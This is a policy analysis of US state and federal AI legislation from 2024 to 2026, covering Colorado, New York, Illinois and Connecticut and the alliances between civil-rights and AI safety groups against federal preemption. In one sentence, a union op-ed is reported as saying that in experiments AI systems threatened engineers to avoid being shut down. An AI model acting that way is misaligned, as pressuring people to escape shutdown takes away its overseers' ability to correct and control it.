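Under the replacement, SB 26-189, people can still sue over discrimination by software under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, and the bill requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer. But a developer is not liable if the deployer used the software in a way the developer had not intended, advertised or agreed to, according to *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by legislative staff. This division of liability is weaker than the joint responsibility in the Sunshine Act.

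The new law works fairly well for a renter whose record wrongly includes someone else's eviction. She would learn that the landlord used screening software, and she could correct the record and ask a person to reconsider. The law does much less for a renter whom the software scored lower because of her race, since it doesn't require anyone to test for bias. California legislators left the same gap in AB 1018 three months later.

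Rodriguez complained that the bill had been "whittled down to no testing, no requirements," though it still requires notices, records and reviews. In Westword's *“Massive Amounts of Money” Doomed Colorado’s Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026), he blamed tech companies' spending and the Trump administration's opposition to AI regulation. Both may have mattered, but Polis and Weiser had wanted to change the law since June 2024, before Trump returned to office.

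The new law's duties begin on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules by then on what companies must disclose after an adverse decision. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) cautioned that xAI's lawsuit could push that date back.

### The People's Alliance for Responsible Technology

In March 2026, 16 organizations launched the People's Alliance for Responsible Technology to lobby on AI in Colorado. Towards Justice's *New Organization Will Protect Everyday Coloradans from Tech Overreach* (2026) lists the members:

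- **Labor:** the Colorado AFL-CIO, Teamsters Local 455, Communications Workers Local 7799, the Colorado Education Association, the sheet metal and transportation workers' union, and the Boulder chapter of the American Association of University Professors.
- **Civil rights and civil liberties:** the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition, the A. Philip Randolph Institute in Denver and the Women's Foundation of Colorado.
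- **Consumer, economic and civic groups:** AARP Colorado, the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, the Community Economic Defense Project, Towards Justice, Colorado Common Cause and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

The alliance demanded that people know when AI affects an important decision about them, be able to challenge the outcome, and have recourse when companies cause harm. Its demands did not include impact assessments or a private right of action, although several members had asked for both in 2024.

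Dennis Dougherty of the AFL-CIO, speaking for the alliance, told The Gazette that the group was "cautiously optimistic" about the working group's draft. He said the draft offered a way to hold developers and businesses accountable, and that the alliance would watch what companies had to disclose. The draft met most of the alliance's narrower demands, and at least one member, the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, had helped write it. The alternatives had also become worse, because the coalition had failed to pass the Sunshine Act and the 2024 law was being challenged in court, and the attorney general had never liked that law.

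The alliance's members took different positions at the first hearing, on May 5. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists the ACLU, the Cross-Disability Coalition, the Community Economic Defense Project, the Education Association and the Consumer Health Initiative in support. Towards Justice, the Women's Foundation and the Communications Workers asked for amendments. Two groups outside the alliance, Consumer Reports and the Data & Society Research Institute, also asked for amendments. Nobody testified against the bill.

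In 2024, Consumer Reports supported SB 24-205 and the ACLU wanted it amended. Their positions on the 2026 replacement were effectively reversed. The ACLU told senators that the replacement was an important step toward helping people understand how software shapes decisions about them. Adam Fox of the Consumer Health Initiative, who had sat on the working group, warned that changes could upset a compromise in which everyone had given something up.

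The critics objected mainly to the right to cure, which gives companies time to fix a violation before the state can sue. The working group's draft allowed up to 90 days. Rodriguez cut this to 60 and set the right to expire in 2030, but unions wanted it removed entirely. Jade Kelly of the Communications Workers argued that it took away one of workers' main protections against discrimination, according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026).

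Other witnesses wanted to restore what the bill had dropped. Data & Society asked for yearly audits with published results. Jed Brown, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, predicted far more violations than the attorney general could handle and recommended a private right of action. Even the AFL-CIO, whose director had expressed the alliance's optimism, complained that workers would lose protection without the impact assessments. Few of these groups thought the bill was sufficient, and they disagreed mostly about whether to accept a limited one.

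### Why the safety groups stayed out

Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group based in Washington, do not appear in the lobbying disclosures for SB 24-205 or on the witness lists for the May 2024, May 2025 and May 2026 hearings. None of them signed the 13-group letter or joined the People's Alliance. These records do not cover every letter or private conversation, and they do not show why the groups were absent.

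The students at the April 2024 hearing may be an exception. Encode was a student movement at the time, but The Sum & Substance did not name the students' organization, so there is no good basis for connecting them to Encode.

The simplest explanation for the safety groups' absence is that the law, as enacted, dealt with discrimination and contained nothing on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. The same groups were absent from the registers for AB 2930 and AB 1018 in California, although they were lobbying for other bills there. They also had few other reasons to lobby in Denver in 2026. Vivek's summary of that year's AI legislation covers chatbots, health care, surveillance and data centers, but no bill on frontier AI.

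This explanation fits the first weeks of SB 24-205 less well. As introduced, the bill required developers of general-purpose models to keep a summary of their training data and a copyright policy, according to DataGuidance's *Colorado* (2024). By the April 24 hearing, the bill also required them to document how they trained and tested their models and to tell companies that built on the models about their capabilities and limitations. The official summary of the final law does not mention these duties.

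Safety groups had some reason to care about those provisions, since a year later they campaigned for the disclosure rules in SB 53. But the Colorado duties were meant mainly to benefit other companies and did not require tests for catastrophic risks. The groups also had less than a month to get involved, while SB 1047 was moving through committees in California. Their absence could be explained by limited time just as well as by lack of interest.

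A less flattering possibility is that the safety groups saw Colorado-style laws as a liability. By 2026, Polis had spent two years criticizing the law he signed, business leaders had blamed it for the software company Palantir's move out of the state, and the Justice Department was challenging it in court. A group that wanted states to keep regulating frontier models might well have preferred not to defend Colorado's law as an example.

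The timing is evidence against this as the main explanation. The groups were already absent in April 2024, before Colorado had a law that could embarrass them. If they had later seen the law as a threat to their own bills, they could have joined the calls to narrow or repeal it in 2025 and 2026, when the governor and much of the legislature were receptive. They do not appear among the witnesses who asked for those changes at either May hearing. They may have had private doubts about the law, but the public record fits a lack of involvement better than a decision to keep their distance.

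## New York, Illinois and Connecticut

Colorado only partly tested whether civil-rights and AI safety advocates would help each other, because the state had no frontier AI bill for them to campaign for. New York, Illinois and Connecticut have each dealt with both civil rights and AI safety, in different ways.

| | New York | Illinois | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | SB 315, signed in July 2026 | Whistleblower protections in SB 5, enacted in May 2026 |
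| Discrimination | New York AI Act, which passed only the Senate | HB 3773 of 2024, on employment | Hiring-software rules in SB 5 |
| One text or two | Two | Two | One |

New York largely repeated California's pattern. Parents, youth groups and a public-employee union helped a frontier-AI bill become law, while civil-rights advocates backed an anti-discrimination bill that failed. The legislators behind the two bills again supported each other more openly than most of the organizations did.

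### New York's RAISE Act

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which passed both houses on June 12, 2025. It required the largest AI developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model, review them every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The critical harms it covered included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and damage of at least $1 billion, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. It did not include a private right of action.

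Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version on December 19, closer to California's SB 53. According to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, developers no longer have to publish a safety plan before releasing a model, and the maximum fine for repeat violations fell from $30 million to $3 million. New York still went further than California in some respects. The sponsors' press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), highlights the 72-hour deadline, compared with 15 days in California, and a new enforcement office funded by developers' fees. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

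### Who campaigned for RAISE

New York's bill histories list sponsors, votes and actions, but not the organizations that supported or opposed a bill. Anyone tracing the RAISE coalition has to rely on letters, op-eds and press releases, which overrepresent groups that wanted publicity.

Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, also promoted RAISE, but much of the public campaign came from groups concerned with social media and children. Accountable Tech (2025) supported the bill alongside youth activists. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) cosigned a coalition letter in November and, with ParentsTogether, organized a letter from more than 150 New York parents in December.

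In the December letter (The Tech Oversight Project, 2025), the parents argued that social media companies had often known their products were hurting young people and had chosen to do nothing. They wrote that RAISE would keep New York from repeating that mistake with AI. California's child-safety groups had made the same argument for SB 53. It has the same weakness here, because harm to one child would fall far below RAISE's threshold.

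Wayne Spence, president of the Public Employees Federation (PEF), a union, made the case for RAISE without relying on a labor issue. *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, a newspaper op-ed he wrote with Bores in November 2025, warned that AI could help people develop viruses and that in experiments AI systems had threatened engineers to avoid being shut down (Spence and Bores, 2025). It compared the bill to asbestos and lead inspections and did not mention layoffs, surveillance at work or biased hiring.

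Other supporters hoped for protections that RAISE did not offer. Dance/NYC's *Urge Govenor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025) presented the bill as a step toward protecting dancers' creative work from theft, though such theft is not among the severe risks the bill covers. The arts group also said the bill protected whistleblowers and required third-party audits. The sponsors' summary of the signed law includes neither provision, though developers must explain how they use outside assessors.

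### The New York AI Act

Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's technology committee, sponsored the New York AI Act, a bill on automated decisions. The version the State Senate printed in May 2026 covered decisions about work, education, housing, health care, finance and legal services, among others. Developers and users of high-risk AI would have had to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination. People would have learned at the outset that AI was involved in a decision about them, and could have appealed the decision to a trained person with the authority to change it.

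Independent auditors would have examined developers every year. Companies that used the software would have needed two audits in about the first 18 months, then one every two years. An auditor could not have worked for the company in the previous 12 months, and its fee could not have depended on the result. Gonzalez kept the kind of testing that legislators in Colorado and California removed from their measures in 2026.

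Established civil-rights and privacy groups supported the bill. EPIC (2025) wrote a memo in favor of it. Gonzalez held a hearing in January 2026, and the *Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026) records support from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the Consumer Federation of America, the NAACP's New York conference and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (STOP), a privacy group. The unions Communications Workers of America District 1 and New York City's DC 37, which together represent almost 300,000 workers, also supported it.

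Rahnold Thomas of the NAACP illustrated why these groups wanted testing by describing AI used in a workforce program for low-income communities. Because some applicants had a record of lateness, the system began to favor people who lived near the office, which screened out residents of Queens and the Bronx. Nobody had set it up to consider race or income. Thomas argued that existing laws that depend on intent can miss this kind of discrimination.

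Industry witnesses replied that existing law was enough and that few qualified auditors existed. Danny Manimbo of Schellman disputed the claim about auditors, testifying that accredited bodies already audit companies under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Schellman has an interest in the matter because it could sell such audits.

STOP supported the bill but partly agreed with the industry about audits. Its witness, Corinne Worthington, said no existing framework had clear pass-fail criteria for algorithms, and proposed that New York write its own. Gonzalez's May text instead accepts a satisfactory ISO 42001 audit as compliance, while allowing the attorney general to add rules. This would make the audits easier to carry out. But the standard concerns how a company manages AI, so a satisfactory result might not show whether a particular hiring tool is biased.

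The bill's supporters also suffered a setback on enforcement. At the hearing, EPIC, STOP and the New Economy Project, an economic-justice group, had praised the bill's private right of action. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 1169*, an earlier summary, lists both that right and enforcement by the attorney general. BillTrack50's *NY S01169*, which covers the 2026 bill, mentions only enforcement by the attorney general.

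The May text also exempted state and local government. California's public agencies had fought AB 1018 over its costs, so an exemption could spare New York's bill some powerful opponents. But the exemption also excluded one of the unions' best examples, a tool that New York City's child-welfare agency used to pick families for investigation. Odetty Tineo of DC 37 had testified about the tool, and an audit found that it relied on data more than a decade old and on factors that stood in for race and income.

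The Senate passed the bill with 51 votes on June 12, 2025, and again with 48 on June 3, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Relates to the development and use of certain artificial intelligence systems*. Despite the concessions, the Assembly did not pass it either time. The first Senate vote came on the day RAISE passed the legislature, so the two bills may have competed for time in 2025. Competition with RAISE cannot explain the second failure, which came six months after Hochul signed RAISE.

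### Support across the two bills

RAISE's sponsors also supported rules against discrimination. Gounardes voted for the New York AI Act both times. Bores is listed as a sponsor of its Assembly version, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the civil rights law and the executive law* (2025). In January 2025, five months before RAISE passed, he introduced his own bill against algorithmic discrimination, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025).

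Gonzalez returned the support by including RAISE with her own bill in a 2025 legislative package. The New York State Senate announcement shows the AFL-CIO, PEF, EPIC, STOP and Common Sense Media taking part. Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations* also reports that unions, youth-safety groups and privacy advocates backed that year's effort. This is the closest New York came to a joint campaign. But a group can attend a package's launch because it cares about one bill in it, so attendance does not show that EPIC supported RAISE or that Common Sense Media supported the New York AI Act.

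CDT has the best record of favoring both RAISE and the New York AI Act. After Hochul signed RAISE, CDT's director for state engagement, Travis Hall, applauded New York and California but called their laws "the starting point, not the finish line." A month later he testified for the New York AI Act. His praise for RAISE came too late to help it pass, so CDT was not a dual supporter in the way SEIU California and TechEquity were. Still, it shows that a group focused on present harms could welcome a frontier law and ask for more.

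The position of NYCLU, the ACLU's New York affiliate, is harder to establish. In testimony on automated decisions, it recommended state guidance on AI in insurance and two other bills, the Digital Fairness Act and the BOT Act, which concerns workplace technology. The BOT Act's bill number in the testimony is older than the one in Gonzalez's report, so the testimony probably predates RAISE. It is evidence of what NYCLU wanted on discrimination, but not of its view on frontier models.

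The safety groups did little visible work for the New York AI Act. None of the labor, advocate or community witnesses at the January hearing came from a safety group. Their absence is weaker evidence than absence from a California register would be, because Gonzalez's committee chose at least some of the witnesses, while any organization can upload a letter in Sacramento. Still, there is no sign that Encode or the parents' groups campaigned for Gonzalez's bill as they had for RAISE.

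The sponsors worked together more easily on children's use of chatbots. In 2026, Gonzalez and Bores passed a bill to stop chatbots from simulating companionship with minors or encouraging self-harm (Route Fifty's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026)). Common Sense Media had pushed for such protections. That May, Gonzalez had also promoted the New York AI Act during a week of events on chatbots and data centers, joined by Common Sense Media, social workers and the environmental group Food & Water Watch (New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymembers Steve Otis and Michaelle Solages Wrap* (2026)). Her coalition was growing more around children and the environment than around catastrophic risk.

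### Illinois

Illinois already had a law on AI discrimination in employment, HB 3773 of 2024, when its legislators took up frontier models. Its civil-rights advocates therefore had less to fear from a frontier bill, and perhaps less to gain by bargaining over it, than advocates in New York or California, who were still trying to pass a similar law.

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as modeled largely on SB 53 and RAISE, but with the first state requirement for independent safety audits of frontier models. The audits begin in January 2028, a year after the whistleblower protections take effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

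Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor of SB 315, argued for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*). The House passed the bill unanimously (Capitol News Illinois, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). One commentator told WTTW News that the bill was a positive development but a low baseline, and worried that such modest standards might become the long-term norm (*Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*).

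A unanimous vote does not show who lobbied for a bill. Illinois records individual positions on witness slips, so finding who supported both SB 315 and HB 3773 would require comparing the slips for the two bills. That comparison should exclude the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act*, which shares SB 315's name but is a separate bill that stalled in May 2026. Encode counts SB 315 among its wins, which is evidence that one safety group supported the bill but does not show whether any civil-rights group did.

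The new audits could still matter to both groups. At the New York hearing in January, Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance argued against outside audits because standards were still developing and no professional body certified AI auditors. Six months later, Illinois required outside audits of the companies that build the most powerful models. An auditor who checks safeguards against bioweapons isn't necessarily competent to test a résumé screener for bias, so the industry's objection remains. But the Illinois requirement gives auditing firms a reason to hire and train people, and it gives civil-rights advocates a precedent to cite.

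Supporters of frontier bills also have a model law that keeps spreading, which civil-rights advocates lack. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially harmonized" and expects them to work as a national standard. Gonzalez had tried to align her discrimination bill with the approaches in Colorado and Connecticut, but by the end of May 2026, Colorado had replaced its law with a weaker one and Connecticut had also given up on a broad law.

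### Connecticut

Senator James Maroney, who had helped develop Colorado's 2024 bill, wanted a similar law in Connecticut. Pluribus News reported that his first two bills targeted algorithmic discrimination in areas such as employment, health care and housing. The Senate passed one in 2024 and a heavily amended one in 2025, but the House took up neither because Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto.

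The 2024 bill, SB 2, already contained concessions to business. Future of Privacy Forum's *Setting the Stage* explains that only the attorney general could have enforced it, and that until mid-2026 companies would have had 60 days to fix violations. Lamont worried that the 2025 bill, also numbered SB 2, could hamper innovation. Maroney did get some housing-related protections into an update of the state's data privacy law that year.

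His 2026 bill, SB 5, took a narrower approach to discrimination but covered more subjects, including hiring software, companion chatbots, whistleblowers, help for workers and students, and incentives for the AI industry. He combined material from several committees in a late strike-all amendment, which replaces a bill's whole text (PPC Land, *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models*, 2026). The Senate passed the amended bill 32 to 4 on April 21. The House then passed it 131 to 17 (CT Mirror, 2026), and it became law in May.

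Connecticut's SB 5 combined discrimination rules with a frontier provision, but both were narrower than their counterparts in New York. The rules on automated decisions cover employment but not lending or health care. Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) describes a section that stops frontier developers from punishing employees who report certain catastrophic risks, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* also describes the frontier provisions as whistleblower protections. PPC Land's broader phrase, "frontier model safety requirements," makes them sound like RAISE.

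It is not clear that any group of advocates asked for this combination. The record clearly connects only Maroney to it, and after two defeats he had practical reasons to put many popular subjects into one bill. The late amendment also makes earlier testimony harder to use, because someone who spoke in committee for hiring rules or chatbot limits had not necessarily seen them in the same bill as protections for employees of frontier developers.

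### Separate bills and combined bills

Because the bills were separate, groups could easily support a cause outside their usual work. PEF's president could endorse rules on dangerous models without taking a position on audits of hiring software, and the NAACP could testify about hiring without deciding whether AI might escape human control. This helped RAISE gain allies quickly, but those allies had no obligation to join the harder fight over the New York AI Act, and few seem to have done so.

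Companies could also support one bill and oppose the other. In June 2025, a coalition of start-ups and venture capital firms sent legislators a memo against RAISE and other AI bills, according to Route Fifty's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). That gave the backers of both bills a common opponent. By December, after the changes to RAISE, OpenAI and Anthropic had expressed support for it. The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed RAISE's alignment with California's law, and four weeks later one of the group's officials testified against the New York AI Act. A super PAC supported by OpenAI's Greg Brockman was still spending millions against Bores, a backer of RAISE, but large parts of the industry had accepted the frontier law while still resisting the discrimination bill.

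Gonzalez's 2025 package was a compromise between separate bills and a single combined bill. It put advocates for both causes at the same event, but legislators could still pass one bill without the other, and they passed RAISE but not Gonzalez's own bill.

Connecticut's combined bill prevented that at the final vote, because legislators could not vote for the frontier provision without also voting for the hiring rules. It probably did less to build an alliance, since a union that backed SB 5 for its hiring rules or layoff notices would also have backed the frontier whistleblower section, whether or not it cared about catastrophic risk. An endorsement of a combined bill is therefore weaker evidence of cooperation than separate letters supporting two bills.

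Combining the hiring rules with a section on frontier AI whistleblowers may have helped the rules reach Governor Lamont's desk, which Maroney's broader bills never did. But Maroney had also dropped most of what those bills covered and added incentives for industry, and either change could have mattered more to Lamont than the whistleblower section.

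## The shared campaign against federal preemption

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws to the federal budget bill. This preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, threatened both groups of advocates. The ban would have applied to any state law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, which included both frontier AI laws and discrimination laws like Colorado's. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 national organizations, quoted this wording in a letter to senators.

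Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) made the same point from the safety side. It warned that the ban would block bills like SB 1047 and RAISE, as well as state rules on algorithms generally. Congress offered no federal protections in exchange, so neither civil-rights nor safety advocates could gain anything by giving up the other's laws.

### The letters of May and June 2025

Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, ran the largest letter campaign. More than 140 organizations signed its first letter, sent to House leaders on May 19, according to the group's *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025). Two days later, Encode joined Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance in helping to lead a separate letter from 77 groups. The signatories focused on children and warned that the ban would block state rules on sexualized AI companions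 and social media algorithms, as well as whistleblower protections (Common Sense Media, 2025).

The House passed the budget bill on May 22. The Senate then made certain federal broadband grants conditional on states accepting the ban.

The clearest case of cooperation is Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter that about 140 organizations sent to the Senate on June 25. Encode and ARI signed it alongside the Leadership Conference, the Greenlining Institute, TechEquity, EPIC, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the Service Employees International Union. Greenlining and Encode had not appeared together on the California registers for SB 1047, AB 2930 or AB 1018.

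Most of the signers' examples were of present harms, such as biased health care decisions, chatbots that encouraged children to hurt themselves, and deepfake pornography. The signers also warned that unregulated AI could help people attack critical infrastructure or make biological weapons. The two safety groups therefore endorsed a case based mainly on other groups' issues.

Civil-rights advocates also campaigned on their own. The Leadership Conference's June letter, which defended Colorado's 2024 law by name, had more than 50 other signers, none of them a catastrophic-risk group. Organizations did not have to agree on what such laws should require to defend the states' right to pass them. The ACLU and EFF signed the letter, even though the ACLU's California affiliate and EFF had opposed AB 2930.

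### Why the Senate voted 99 to 1

Republicans had enough votes to pass the budget bill without Democrats, so whether the ban passed depended on Republicans who disliked it. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, the journalist Nicky Woolf names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among the senators who rebelled. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors wrote that they supported the budget bill but could not support taking away states' power to protect their citizens.

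State officials had their own reasons to object to the ban. Encode publicized a letter opposing it from 260 state lawmakers, led by a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota. The National Conference of State Legislatures called the ban a "clear overreach," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The ban would have stopped attorneys general from enforcing their states' AI laws. Demand Progress and its cosigners listed seven states, including Alabama and Texas, whose attorneys general had shown interest in enforcing such laws.

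Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a compromise that shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws. The NAACP, the Future of Life Institute, Encode and many child-safety groups jointly opposed it, partly because even exempted laws could not have placed an "undue" burden on AI. Others, including Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster and former Trump adviser, also complained to Blackburn's office. She gave up on the compromise and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to strike the ban. The Senate passed the amendment 99–1 on July 1.

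Senators opposed the ban less strongly than the margin suggests. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told Woolf that everyone had realized the votes weren't there, and supporters then had little reason to go on record for a measure that would fail. The joint letters probably helped unite the ban's opponents on the left, but they are unlikely to have swayed Hawley, Paul or Bannon. Republican governors and worries about children better explain the decisive defections.

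In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Anton Leicht argues that child-safety groups and unions could easily unite against the ban because it threatened "everyone's favorite idea." He expected them to have much more trouble agreeing on specific laws. The vote preserved the states' freedom to pass those laws, including the frontier bills that *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) found pending in California, New York and Michigan.

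### The executive order of December 2025

*AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes how Republicans tried again on November 20, this time through the annual defense bill. The day before, Demand Progress (2025) and its allies had sent Congress another joint letter that repeated the June warning about both discrimination and "unpredictable safety risks." Congress left preemption out of the defense bill in December.

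On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Maya Wiley, the Leadership Conference's president, responded that the administration refused to give up on its failed ban, and cited the 99–1 vote (The Leadership Conference (2025)). In a joint response published by the national Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights, she criticized the order for threatening to sue states and withdraw federal funds, and called its exemptions "hollow carveouts." She said civil-rights advocates could never support a ban on local protections when no federal safeguards existed.

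Some safety advocates had meanwhile turned to election spending. While the order was still a draft, Leicht reported in *The Night Before Preemption* that a new pro-safety super PAC would oppose Leading the Future, an industry-backed super PAC that was spending $10 million to promote preemption. A key figure behind the safety group had compared the political damage from voting for preemption to that from voting for the Iraq War.

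### The Great American AI Act

The alliance faced its most serious test in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while letting states regulate how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have required large frontier developers to meet disclosure and reporting rules similar to those in SB 53 and undergo outside audits twice a year.

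Unlike the 2025 ban, this draft offered safety groups much of what they had sought in the states. ARI still opposed it and ran advertisements in Trahan's home state, Massachusetts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said this attention did not justify preempting state laws.

Civil-rights advocates had a more basic objection to what the draft left out. "Leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable," Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference said at a press conference ARI hosted, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). ARI also released a letter from more than 200 state lawmakers, who warned that the draft could override laws against AI that discriminates against workers or homebuyers.

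ARI also made discrimination part of its case. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) argued that only developers have the records that can show whether a model treats people differently by race, gender or disability. Its claim that nobody can fix such bias after development went too far, because an employer can at least test a hiring tool and stop using it. But rules requiring developers to test for bias would have been vulnerable to preemption under the draft, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought it would almost certainly displace Colorado's replacement law too.

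In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), more than 130 signers urged Congress on June 18 to reject the draft. They argued that development and use cannot be clearly separated because developers have to train a model not to do harm. Their examples included a model that explains how to build a bioweapon and an algorithm that denies loans because of race.

The Alliance for Secure AI signed alongside TechEquity, Equal Rights Advocates, UnidosUS and the Service Employees International Union. ARI, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund did not sign. ARI was campaigning against the draft, and the Leadership Conference, another opponent, did not sign either, so a missing signature does not indicate support. Ted Lieu, a House Democratic leader, described "intense" pushback from the civil-rights, labor and AI safety communities (AM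 860 The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*).

### Two letters compared

The groups overlapped much less in what they asked for than in their objections to preemption. Twenty organizations wrote to the Senate about advanced AI on September 16, 2026, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They cited that summer's AI incidents and whistleblower accounts, and warned of catastrophic and possibly existential risks.

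Nine months earlier, 64 organizations had signed a letter led by Americans for Financial Reform (EPIC, 2025). *Oppose the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (Americans for Financial Reform, 2025) objected to a bill that would let financial firms seek waivers from consumer and investor protection laws when they used AI. An agency that found an "immediate danger" to consumers would have needed a court order to withdraw a waiver.

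The table lists every organization that signed the September letter and shows which of them had also signed the financial letter.

| Type of group | Signers of the September letter | Also signed the financial letter |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety and AI policy | Alliance for Secure AI, ARI, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, FAR.AI, Future of Life Institute, Secure AI Project | None |
| Consumer and economic justice | Consumer Reports, Economic Security Project Action, Public Citizen | All three |
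| Democracy and tech policy | Common Cause, Demand Progress Action, Issue One, Public Knowledge, The Tech Oversight Project | None |
| Children and families | Common Sense Media, Design It For Us, Institute for Family Studies | None |
| Other | CommonDefense.us, Humans in Control | None |

No union or established civil-rights organization signed the September letter. The financial letter's other 61 signers included the Leadership Conference, the ACLU, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, UnidosUS, the National Fair Housing Alliance, EPIC and two unions, along with many legal-aid and community-lending groups.

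The letters' demands differed almost as much as their signers.

| Demand or concern | September letter | Financial letter |
|---|---|---|
| Binding government safety standards for advanced AI | Yes | No |
| Mandatory, independent audits of AI models | Yes | No |
| States free to go further than federal law | Yes | No |
| Full enforcement of existing civil-rights and consumer law when financial firms use AI | No | Yes |
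| Discrimination in lending | No | Yes |
| Disclosure to customers and remedies for errors | No | Yes |
| Privacy | No | Yes |
| Whistleblowers and children's use of chatbots | Mentioned as deserving attention | No |

The September letter contained no request about discrimination, not even among the "other important measures" that its signers thought Congress should consider. Its request to preserve state powers would have helped protect state discrimination laws, but only indirectly.

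The financial letter's omission of catastrophic risk is less surprising, because its signers were responding to a bill about banks and other financial firms. A July 2026 letter from The Leadership Conference (2026) and its allies is a fairer comparison because, like the September letter, it set out what its signers wanted from broad federal AI legislation. They asked House Democrats for mandatory bias testing, stronger privacy rules and protections for workers. They also wanted Congress to write disparate impact liability into law, which would make companies responsible for unjustified discriminatory effects even if nobody intended them.

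The Leadership Conference returned to the subject in August, when a Senate committee considered several technology bills. In *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026), the group and its allies called the session a missed opportunity and again asked for protection against bias.

Americans for Financial Reform sent its letter again in May 2026, this time with 90 organizations. The new version, *Oppose the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2026), added a sentence about cybersecurity threats from advanced systems such as Anthropic's Mythos, so civil-rights and consumer groups were now citing a frontier model in their case for supervising banks. Demand Progress also signed, four months before its lobbying affiliate signed the September letter.

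Public Citizen and Economic Security Project Action are the strongest links between the two sides. Each signed the September letter, both versions of the financial letter, the Leadership Conference's June 2025 letter, and Demand Progress's letters of June 2025 and June 2026.

### Suspicion of a separate deal

The groups jointly opposed a broad ban on state AI laws, but a federal law that protected only frontier rules could divide them. In the fall of 2025, Leicht urged safety advocates to accept broader preemption of state AI laws in exchange for narrow federal rules on frontier models. He advised them against adding "the standard current-harms-language," because this would make the deal less attractive to industry.

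Leicht also proposed starting the talks in private. He suggested that safety groups with close ties to the wider coalition could express mild reservations in public while telling congressional offices that they were not fighting the deal. He acknowledged that this would strain their relations with their allies. Civil-rights advocates could reasonably find the advice alarming, but Leicht was trying to change safety groups' strategy and was not speaking for those groups.

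His argument, in turn, rested on distrust of the other groups. He doubted that they would defend a frontier provision if dropping it could save a bill they cared about. He also feared that child-safety and labor groups might start meeting without safety advocates to avoid attacks from industry super PACs.

In a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower groups supported a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers but called it "in no way a fair exchange" for broad preemption. They pointed out that whistleblowers would have fewer violations to report if Congress removed the state laws.

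In 2026, Bullock, who describes himself as "an AI safety guy," predicted that an overwhelming majority of safety advocates would support the Great American AI Act, or stay neutral, if it clearly displaced only state laws on frontier AI. This narrower deal would be less of a betrayal than Leicht's bargain because it would not sacrifice discrimination laws. But the Leadership Conference's July letter asked Congress to exclude any preemption language, so even this deal could split the coalition.

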